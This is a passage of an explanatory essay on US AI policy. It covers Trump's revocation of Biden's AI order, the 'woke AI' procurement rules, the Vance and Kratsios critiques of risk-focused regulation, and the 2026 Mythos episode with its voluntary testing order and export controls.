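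The argument is serious, but it depends on liability, and Biden's order created no liability for a model's output. Colorado's law is also not closely related to rewriting history, since its main duties concern AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending.

### Trump's order on "woke AI"

Six months after the revocation, Trump used federal purchasing to pursue the opposite aim. In Executive Order 14319, signed on 23 July 2025, he wrote that officials should be slow to regulate how models on the private market work. But he told agencies to buy a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, only if it follows two principles.

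The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Contracts must include these principles. If a vendor breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order also makes the neutrality principle easier to meet, since vendors can comply by disclosing any ideological judgments through documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

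Russell Vought, the budget office's director, issued the detailed rules on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), he told agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its testing, user guidance, and a way to report bad outputs. Most large developers already publish the first three.

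An agency that wants more information can ask about training, content filters and the results of bias tests, such as tests that give a model matched pairs of prompts on political topics. It can also ask whether the vendor uses red-teaming to guard against "incidents of bias in generated output", a phrase that closely resembles the wording in section 3(d) of Biden's order. Agencies need only apply the guidance "where practicable" to image generators, the source of the best-known example in Trump's order.

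The law firm Crowell & Moring read the memo mainly as a set of disclosure requirements, as the title of its *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* suggests. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, but progress has been uneven. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its contracting officers in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. It postponed the clause that month, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

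A revised version that followed in the summer requires contractors to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" under the two principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, filed its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

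### Whether the order sets an ideological test of its own

Critics object that Trump's order replaces one ideology with another. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning". The order names only one dogma, DEI, and its description of DEI includes "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism".

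Some of these are subjects of research as well as political slogans. Suppose a federal employee asks a model why two groups are promoted at different rates. The truth-seeking principle requires the model to report the relevant studies, including those on unconscious bias. But a vendor reading the order's description of DEI might decide it is safer to leave those studies out.

Defenders can answer that the government is only choosing what to buy, and that a vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about its judgments. The budget office has also softened the rule. Vought left out the words "such as DEI" when he restated the principle, so the memo bars ideological dogmas in general, and contracting officers who follow it will mostly collect documents.

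The point about disclosure is a good one, and it makes the rule much milder than the order's title suggests. The point about buying is hard to reconcile with the administration's case against Biden. If purchasing rules can push an ideology into products that everyone uses, Trump's can too. His rules are also more direct, because they make a standard for a model's answers a condition of the contract, while Biden's order asked for recommendations to agencies.

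So far the rule may be too weak to have much effect either way. Hickok (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to add the new terms to those contracts only "to the extent practicable", and vendors have little reason to look hard for bias in their own models.

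## The argument that the order was ruled by fear of hypothetical risks

The remaining charge is that Biden's officials issued the order because they were frightened of AI, and so regulated against dangers that nobody had yet seen. Vance gave the best-known version of this complaint at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, but it was Kratsios who later applied it to the order.

### Vance in Paris

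The Paris summit belonged to a series that began in 2023 with a conference on AI safety. Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. According to the transcript, *Remarks* (Vance, 2025), he then set out four priorities:

- keeping American AI the world's "gold standard" and other countries' preferred choice
- avoiding excessive regulation, which "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"
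- keeping AI free from ideological bias and censorship
- using AI to make workers more productive rather than to replace them

Vance's speech was mostly about growth. He compared AI to the steam engine and said that a new industrial revolution would never come if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety".

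Vance also questioned the motives of companies that ask for safety rules. A dominant company can pay compliance costs that would bankrupt a start-up, so a rule meant to protect the public may also protect that company from competitors. He said politicians should ask who benefits when "a massive incumbent" requests regulation. The warning is reasonable for regulation in general but fits Biden's order poorly, because the order's reporting threshold put the main duty on the largest developers and exempted small ones.

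Vance did treat some dangers as real. He promised to stop hostile governments from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten the public. Near the end of his speech, he described holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a weapon that was dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. Preferring opportunity did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he then said, "but focus matters".

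Vance never mentioned Biden or Biden's order in the speech. The only laws he named were the European Union's Digital Services Act and General Data Protection Regulation. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* also presented it as a rejection of European-style regulation. Shivaram (2025) told NPR listeners that Vance had echoed Trump's criticism of Biden's more careful approach. That is a fair inference, since Vance promised that the coming AI Action Plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime".

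Vance's explanation for America's lead fits poorly with the case for revocation. He attributed the lead to the country's "open regulatory environment", which he said had encouraged unparalleled investment in research. Biden's order had been in force for nearly 15 months of the period he was praising, and Trump had revoked it only three weeks before Vance spoke.

### Kratsios and the "spirit of fear"

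In a speech in Austin, Texas, on 14 April 2025, Kratsios accused the Biden administration of "a spirit of fear rather than promise". The prepared text, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (Kratsios, 2025), covers technology policy in general, from nuclear power to supersonic aircraft, and doesn't mention the AI order. He also complained that Biden's officials had "secured American technology poorly", so he was not accusing them of being too cautious in every area.

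On 30 July 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that fear had driven almost all of the previous administration's decisions on AI and that the order embodied that fear. He said the order set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing" and made developers afraid that heavy regulation was coming (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, CSIS, 2025).

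Later in the conversation he called Biden's officials "manically obsessed with existential risk", meaning the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He said they believed the government's only purpose was to minimise that risk, and that the result was a "complete assault" on the AI industry.

The argument depends on three claims: that the risks were speculative, that concern about them dominated the order, and that a government should weigh such risks against its other aims. The disagreement is over the first two. Few people would dispute the third, and the text of Biden's order is consistent with it, since promoting innovation is the second of its eight principles.

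### Testing limits and the eight principles

Kratsios's complaint about testing misdescribes the order. The order required developers above the threshold to report their test results, but it did not limit how companies tested models before release or set a score that models had to reach.

He may have meant the threshold itself, 10^26 operations. It is a round number, and DeepSeek's R1 would have fallen below it. "Arbitrary" is a fair criticism, though Biden had treated the number as provisional.

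The claim that existential risk dominated the order is harder to defend. Safety and security are only one of its eight principles. The order also gives more pages to equity than to the duties on developers, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's statement that, to Biden's officials, "everything else didn't matter". This view is also hard to reconcile with Sacks's complaint that the order promoted DEI.

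A defender of Kratsios could judge what dominated the order by legal force instead of page count. Most of the order told agencies to write reports and guidance, while the part that bound private companies was mainly about dangerous models. By that measure, concern about severe risks did shape the part of the order that mattered most to the industry. Safety also came first in the order's list of principles.

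The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model lists three dangerous abilities. Evading human control comes closest to what people usually mean by existential risk from AI. The other two, helping with weapons and with cyberattacks, are familiar national security concerns.

Whether the risks were speculative depends on the date, and in October 2023 they were largely forecasts. That alone doesn't count against requiring developers to report test results, since the results are a way to find out whether a forecast is coming true. But rules written before a danger appears can use the wrong measure, as the order arguably did with its threshold, and a government might reasonably prefer to wait until it can see the danger before responding.

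### What the administration kept

Trump's officials kept testing models for these risks. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST, and in 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Kratsios told the CSIS audience that nobody at the old institute's founding could really define "safety", with some people taking it to mean DEI and others chemical and biological weapons. He wanted the new centre to work on the science of measurement. He said that biology experts question a model by hand to learn whether it could help make a biological weapon. This gives some answer, but it is slow and hard to standardise.

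The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, also kept the testing. Kratsios, Sacks and the national security adviser oversaw the plan, which directs CAISI to work with other agencies to evaluate leading models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks.

Kratsios called this work "critically important" but said it was "not front and center" in a document of about 30 pages with about 90 other items. The legal site Just Security reported that some AI safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations.

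Biden's order had likewise told the Department of Energy to build tests for nuclear, chemical and biological threats. So by mid-2025, the two administrations agreed that the government should test for much the same dangers. They differed over how prominent that work should be and whether companies should have to contribute to it.

### Mythos and the postponed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The company withheld it from the public and shared it with selected technology companies and financial institutions so they could find and fix flaws in their software first. Mythos reportedly exposed thousands of serious flaws. Finding and exploiting software flaws automatically was one of the three dangerous abilities in Biden's definition, so at least one of the order's hypothetical risks had become real within two and a half years.

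Officials responded by drafting a new executive order. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support. On 21 May, when executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing, Trump postponed it indefinitely. He said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that".

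Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called Trump that day. According to Politico's account, which Kahn relays, he told Trump he feared that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who were both building advanced models, also called the president.

The best defence of revoking Biden's order is that a small duty can lead to a larger one. Sacks's second objection was similar, but he raised it against a scheme that imposed no duty.

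The episode also only partly fits Vance's suspicion of incumbents. Two leading developers supported the scheme, as he might have predicted, but some of the richest men in the industry lobbied against it. Republican voters seem to have been less worried about regulation than either group of executives. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% of these voters wanted the government to test models before release.

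### The June 2026 order

Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he begins by praising his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. He then writes that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations".

Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

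| | Biden's order (EO 14110) | The June 2026 order (EO 14409) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training computation, above 10^26 operations for most models | Hacking ability, measured by classified tests |
| Duty on developers | Report training plans, security, control of weights and test results | None; developers may offer access |
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
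| Risks covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control in the reporting section; discrimination, privacy and jobs elsewhere | Mainly cyberattacks |
| Government access | Information about the model | The model itself, for up to 30 days |

The June order is much narrower than Biden's and is voluntary. But a company that takes part would give the government more than Biden's order required, because an agency with access to a model can run its own tests instead of relying on the company's. The June order's trigger also avoids the criticism that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but the public cannot see the threshold.

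Sacks defended the signed version the same day, in a post on X that NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes. He wrote that the order was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for routine updates. He called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer", because companies could now comply without delaying releases. He also wrote that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime.

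That last claim goes further than the text. Section 3(c) provides only that nothing "in this section" shall be read as authorising a licensing requirement. It does not stop officials from using a different law to impose one.

Accounts differ on how much Sacks had won. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the final order scaled down the draft's oversight. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, found the draft and final order almost identical apart from the number of days and called the result a significant loss for Sacks's side.

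### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law. Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported or transferred Mythos or Fable, a related model already on public sale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers.

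Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to a copy seen by Reuters and reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say that any had done so. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the legal authority as plausible and the facts as murky.

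The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (2026) quotes Lutnick's terms, under which Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and "future models". The White House called the bans "a last resort", according to the foreign policy think tank CEPA (2026).

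Biden's order gave officials no power to withdraw a model from the market. The Commerce Department found that power in export law, which Biden's officials could presumably have used too, so the revocation did not affect it.

OpenAI's next release followed a similar course without a formal order. On 26 June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

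### A return to what Trump revoked, or a consistent policy

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service found evidence for both descriptions. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), published on 9 July, it noted that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in Biden's. But it judged that the June order broadly continues an approach based on voluntary testing and partnerships, with a shift in focus from safety (such as aligning AI with human values) to security (protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks).

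It also pointed out weaknesses in the voluntary design. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

Kratsios's 2025 remarks support the view that the policy is consistent. He said the government should evaluate dangerous capabilities without letting that work dominate, and the June order fits that description. It deals with one kind of risk, and Trump signed it after a model had shown that the risk was real. On this view, the administration waited for evidence and responded in proportion.

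The export controls are harder to fit in because, although they were about security, they weren't voluntary. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* observed that they conflicted with the administration's stated approach. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in effect created an involuntary licensing regime, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

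Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, made the same case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). He conceded that no single step amounts to licensing, but argued that together the steps make a government request work much like a requirement. In his account, officials set the standard, influence who gets early access and approve the release date, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. He added that Biden's order contained only two main categories of regulation, both small by comparison.

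Conner is a critic of the administration, and two companies in one summer are a small sample. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, his account explains OpenAI's behaviour better than the word "voluntary" does. The events of the following weeks matched Sacks's May warning about licensing in practice more closely than his June reassurance.

*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Just Security, 2026) argues that the June order continues Trump's preference for broad executive discretion. This would explain why the administration could reject Biden's published reporting rules and then make decisions about individual models by letter and phone call. It would also explain why some in the industry were "yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation" by late June, according to *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*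 (PYMNTS, 2026).

The text of the voluntary framework would show how much choice developers have. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.
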